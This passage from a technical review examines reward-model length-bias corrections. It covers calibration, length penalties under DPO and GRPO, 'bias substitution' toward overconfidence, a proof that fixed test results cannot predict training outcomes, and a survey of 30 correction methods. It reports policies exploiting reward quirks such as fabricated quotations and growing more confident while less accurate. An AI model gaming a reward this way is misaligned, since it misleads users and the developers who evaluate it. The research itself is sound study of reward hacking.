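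The results suggest that calibration would transfer badly between AlpacaEval and GSM8K. The curves for the four newer reward models rose with length on AlpacaEval and fell on GSM8K. Applying the AlpacaEval curves to GSM8K would probably make these models favor shorter solutions, whereas the GSM8K curves made them favor longer ones. Fein and colleagues had all the scores they needed to test this, and could also have tried each probe on the other source.

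Best-of-64 also shows only part of what a correction would do in reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues call it a coarse stand-in because it always takes the top answer, regardless of how far ahead that answer is. They note that drawing one of the 64 at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), would come closer to the policy that reinforcement learning aims for, and would converge to it as the number of candidates grew. A correction that shrinks the gaps between rewards, as the probe did for the AllenAI model on RewardBench 2, can therefore weaken training without changing any best-of-64 pick.

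## Testing a correction by training a model against it

Best-of-N selects from answers that the policy already had some chance of writing. Reinforcement learning changes those chances and can lead the policy to write answers that appear in no benchmark or sample of 64. A correction that works on stored answers may fail on these new ones. Training a policy on the corrected reward and examining what it writes tests this directly.

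### Why training leaves the test data behind

Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 point above the alternatives. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the best policy under the usual objective multiplies the odds of that answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and writes it 96 percent of the time. In a best-of-64 test, that kind of answer would appear among the candidates for only 6 percent of prompts. A benchmark would miss it unless someone had thought to include such answers.

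Reward models do have preferences of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which found that the model favored responses with triple spaces between words and responses with fabricated quotations attributed to a named official. Few test sets contain either. The auditors caution that a policy trained on the reward won't necessarily learn to exploit such quirks.

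Training against a reward that penalizes length may lead the policy to write answers shorter than most of those used to fit the correction. The policy could shorten its answers by removing repetition, but it could also remove a caveat or a step in an argument. Scores on stored answers do not show which it will remove.

### Calibrated rewards in DPO

Huang and colleagues report the most favorable training results for calibration. They used two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gemma2-9b-it, and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg. For each of the four combinations, they chose DPO training pairs using the original rewards, rewards with the fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, and calibrated rewards. Calibration produced the gains in length-controlled win rate mentioned above, about 9.5 points with Llama and 7 with gemma.

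The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the GRM reward model. The last column is an average over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Rewards used to choose training pairs | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9 | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.0 | 2,438 | 60.9 |
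| Fixed penalty | 48.4 | 1,996 | 62.1 |
| Calibrated | 50.5 | 1,858 | 61.8 |

Training on the original rewards made answers 24 percent longer, while training on the calibrated rewards made them slightly shorter than the starting model's. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is at most about 1.8 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gain of 9.5 points. The table does not show how much the results would vary if Huang and colleagues repeated the training. The fixed penalty, which needs no fitting, produced 7.4 of the 9.5 points.

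The choice of reward models probably helps explain why calibration did better here than in the best-of-64 experiment. FsfairX and GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg both have a strong length bias, but four of the five reward models in that experiment have much less.

DPO also tests a reward less severely than reinforcement learning does. The starting models wrote all the training answers before training began, and Huang and colleagues fitted the calibration curve to those same answers. The reward model never scored anything the trained policy wrote, so training could not reinforce new answers that the corrected reward overrated. The results are good evidence that calibration picks better training pairs, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where a stored curve would have to be applied to answers it was not fitted to.

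The quality measures are also incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues point out that an average over eight benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. Nobody measured whether the policies had become more confident or more flattering.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length correction under reinforcement learning, with a less favorable result. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, using the Skywork reward model described above. The corrected reward was

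r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (tokens in y) / 100

They trained four policies for 600 steps each at every value of λ (0, 4 and 8). They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the policy generates a free-form answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
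| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, computed over ten confidence bands. The measure of sycophancy in the last row did not change significantly as the penalty increased.

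With the strongest penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy held, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called the correction a success. But the policy got many more TriviaQA questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly. The policies trained without a penalty stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, must have caused the damage.

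Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The policy therefore raises its reward by sounding confident instead of by writing longer answers. As further evidence they cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same form of penalty with PPO on three other language models and a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the resulting policy still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals.

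The confidence explanation accounts for only part of the TriviaQA result. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that growth came from lower accuracy, which a more confident tone would not by itself cause. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy's rewards had come to depend more on confidence. They also did not test whether the policy had begun to decline questions, though they consider this unlikely.

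It is also unclear how much bias there was to correct. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, and without a penalty the average length grew by only 12 tokens. A λ of 4 was enough to reverse that growth, with changes in accuracy and confidence that were close to the noise. The clear damage came at a λ of 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter on average than the starting model's. A reasonable interpretation is that this penalty was too strong and that overconfidence was one result.

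Lamparth and colleagues chose the two values of λ without estimating them from data, and they do not report whether either value removed the correlation between length and reward on a test set. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can do harm that a narrow check would miss, but it does not show a correction passing a length test and then failing in training.

TriviaQA accuracy for λ = 8 also varied widely across the four runs. Its 95 percent interval is 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty, and sampling 1,000 questions would account for only about 0.03 in either direction. The experiment used one reward model, one dataset and one small policy. Nobody judged the quality of the trained policies' answers to UltraFeedback prompts, the kind they were trained on, so those answers may have become better or worse.

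### One set of test results, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no improvement to a fixed test set can rule out such failures. Hold the test answers, the reward model, the correction and the true quality of every answer fixed. There are then four starting policies for which training on the corrected reward instead of the original one has four different outcomes:

- Success: quality rises, and no other irrelevant feature of the answers shifts.
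- Success with a side effect: quality rises, but another irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, shifts as well.
- Bias substitution: quality falls or stays the same, and another irrelevant feature shifts.
- Overcorrection: quality falls, and no other irrelevant feature shifts.

The test data are identical in all four cases, so every accuracy, correlation or win rate computed from them is identical too, even if the true quality of each test answer is known.

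The proof uses a simple linear example. Describe each answer by its length ℓ, its confidence c and its quality q, measured in standard deviations from the average. People care only about quality, but the reward model adds up all three:

r = ℓ + c + q

In the test data, the three features are uncorrelated, and a regression gives length a weight of 1. The correction subtracts the length term, leaving r′ = c + q, and is perfect on this data.

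Now suppose the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution in which the three features can be correlated. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β). For a normal distribution and a linear reward, this moves the averages and leaves the spread alone. The average of any feature rises by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Average quality therefore rises by

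Cov(q, ℓ + c + q) / β with the original reward, and
Cov(q, c + q) / β with the corrected one.

The difference between the two is the effect of the correction:

change in quality = −Cov(ℓ, q) / β

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers, which the test data do not contain. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if that policy's longer answers tend to be better, because the reward was also raising quality, and improves quality if they tend to ramble. Similarly, average confidence changes by −Cov(ℓ, c) / β.

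The table shows this calculation for four starting policies, with β equal to 1 and no correlation between confidence and quality. The last column uses a different comparison, explained below.

| Cov(ℓ, c) | Cov(ℓ, q) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome | Change in quality at equal drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect | +0.72 |
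| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution | +0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection | −0.09 |

The name "bias substitution" fits the third policy poorly. Its confidence falls, but this does no harm because confidence is unrelated to quality here. Quality drops, as it does under the fourth policy, because longer answers were better. The third policy still meets the definition, which counts any shift in an irrelevant feature, in either direction, whether or not the shift contributes to the drop in quality.

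Some of the loss also comes from comparing the two rewards at the same β. The corrected reward has one fewer term, so in three of the four cases it varies less among the policy's answers, and the same β holds the policy closer to its starting point. The last column shows the results when β is lowered for the corrected reward until both policies have the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting point. Quality then rises under the third policy and falls only slightly under the fourth. A developer still could not distinguish the fourth policy from the others using the test data, but would avoid most of the apparent damage by retuning β after the correction.

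### When test answers can stand in for training

The proof requires test answers that do not come from the starting policy. If they do come from it, and β is known, a developer can estimate the result of training without doing any. The method is to weight each sampled answer by how much training would favor it:

estimated quality = Σ q · exp(r/β) / Σ exp(r/β)

The sums are over the sampled answers to one prompt, and the developer averages the result over prompts. Repeating the calculation with r′ gives the effect of the correction, and replacing q with confidence or another feature shows whether that feature would shift. The 64 answers to each GSM8K question in the best-of-64 experiment would suit this method because they came from a single policy and each is either right or wrong.

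Lamparth and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable when training would concentrate on answers that the starting policy rarely writes. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then N weighted answers carry about as much information as N · exp(−s²/β²) unweighted ones. For 64 answers, that is about 24 when β equals s, but about one when β is half of s, so a single answer then determines the estimate. Reweighting can therefore replace a training run only if the run would keep the policy close to where it started.

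### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

The theorem shows that identical test results can be followed by different outcomes, but not how often this happens. The starting policies used in practice may be similar enough that benchmark scores predict outcomes fairly well.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the result of optimizing a policy against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each one, by best-of-N and by PPO. They then treated each of the other reward models in turn as the true reward and measured how far the resulting policy fell short by that standard. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under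 best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, or 0.67 with a moderate drift penalty. Adding more answers per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

Reward models with better benchmark scores tend to produce better policies, but a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60 percent of the variation in rank unexplained. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. This matters for length corrections because they often change accuracy by only a point or two. The ten reward models differed by design in how noisy their training labels were, so the correlation is probably lower among reward models as similar as a corrected and an uncorrected one.

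Malik and colleagues found that reward models with different benchmark scores can produce policies that perform about equally well. Four of their reward models, built from the same family of language models as the policy and trained on similar prompts, scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained on them with PPO all averaged between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tasks. Reward models from a different family, or trained on other kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but produced weaker policies when used in PPO.

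Benchmarks can also miss an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) in which further training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point. Human raters nevertheless found the policy trained on it more useful, by 57.8 to 50.9 percent.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that propose or test ways to reduce reward biases, most of them concerned with length. They asked whether each work measured the quality of a trained or selected policy, and whether it tracked features other than the one it set out to correct.

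Five works show quality falling in at least one setting. In one of them, Singhal and colleagues tried length balancing. In simulated comparisons with a policy trained on the ordinary reward, the balanced version won 57 percent of the time on Stack but only 44 percent on RLCD. With Park and colleagues' penalty, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56 to 45 percent in one setting. Calibration and the probe are among the five only because of their best-of-64 results, where the losses may be noise.

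Another twelve works report better policies, some by a large margin, but do not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. Tianqi Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model on answers paired with the wrong prompts, so that it would learn to ignore features unrelated to the prompt. A policy trained on its rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5 percent, up from 33.5 percent, and wrote shorter answers. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did track refusals and found that using their correction in best-of-N sampling raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

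The other thirteen works do not isolate the correction's effect on a policy. Lamparth and colleagues found no work among the 30 with the evidence they consider necessary to certify a success, and none that measured a trained policy's confidence.

That conclusion is less damning than it sounds. Lamparth and colleagues introduced the definitions that determine what evidence is required, so earlier researchers could hardly have set out to provide it. "Not certified" does not mean "failed", and twelve reports of better policies are evidence for corrections even if each is incomplete. Where a work gave no margin of error, the survey also classified it by the sign of the change alone.

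Results for the same method also differ between research groups, which is a stronger reason for caution. Chen and colleagues reported that policies trained with ODIN did better than ordinary ones at equal length. When Bu and colleagues reimplemented it, the policy roughly tied with the uncorrected one. In Kim and colleagues' version, the length-controlled win rate was 12.2 percent, compared with 19.0 for the uncorrected reward and 17.0 for the starting model. Their policy may have ended up worse than its starting point because of a faulty training run. But results would also differ between groups if a correction's success depends on the policy and the data.

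### The recommended tests and their cost

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a set of tests for anyone who claims that a correction works.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run, and measure quality | Whether the policy's answers improve | A policy, and a judge that does not share the reward's criteria |
| Track other features of the policy's answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy | Side effects and bias substitution | A way to measure each feature |
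| Report the spread of rewards before and after the correction | Whether the correction strengthened or weakened training | Scores on a fixed set of answers |
| Repeat with a second starting policy from a different family | Whether the outcome depends on the policy | Another full set of runs |
| Fit the correction on a second dataset, such as one labeled by people instead of a language model | Whether the outcome depends on the fitting data | Another dataset and more runs |
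| If quality does not improve, apply only part of the correction | Whether it was too strong or removed useful information | A run for each strength |

The last test compares training on the partly and fully corrected rewards with training on the uncorrected reward. If applying half the correction improves quality but applying all of it does not, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, length probably carried information about quality that the reward model needs.

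Lamparth and colleagues do not report how much time or money their experiment took, but the number of training runs gives an idea. They did 12 runs with a 3-billion-parameter policy, each on a single rented GPU. Comparing a corrected reward with an uncorrected one on two starting policies takes 16 runs, four for each combination of reward and policy. Fitting the correction on a second dataset adds 8, and trying three partial strengths adds 24. A research group working with small models can afford these 48 short runs, but they would be a serious expense with large models.

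Best-of-N takes much less compute than training a model against the corrected reward. A developer generates and scores the candidates once, and can then try any number of score adjustments on them with little extra work beyond judging the selected answers. A correction that acts during reward-model training, such as ODIN or DIR, requires a new reward model for every change of strength or dataset. However, Malik and colleagues' results show that a reward model can do well in best-of-N and poorly in PPO.

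### Is the standard too strict?

Taken literally, this definition of success requires that no irrelevant feature shifts, which will almost never happen when answers get shorter. Lamparth and colleagues therefore allow a margin based on statistical noise, but that makes the verdict depend on the size of the experiment. A trivial change in formatting counts as a side effect if there are enough answers, and a large rise in overconfidence may not count if there are too few. They also choose not to adjust for the number of features tested, so false alarms become more likely as a developer tracks more of them. Lamparth and colleagues mention a version of a more sensible alternative, which is to base the margin on how large a shift would matter to users.

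It is also debatable whether an improvement with a side effect should count as less than a success. If the measure of quality captured everything people care about, it would already account for the side effect. Tracking confidence separately is useful because real measures of quality are incomplete, as the contrast between MMLU and TriviaQA shows. But the list of features can never be complete either, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that passing the test shows only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

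The requirement to test a correction on a policy's own answers is harder to dismiss, because the correction is usually meant to improve those answers. How much testing is reasonable depends on the claim. A developer training one particular policy can test the correction on that policy, check a few features that would do harm if they shifted, and ignore how the correction behaves elsewhere. A researcher who presents a correction as a general remedy for length bias needs to test it with at least the second starting policy and the second fitting dataset, since changing either can change the outcome.
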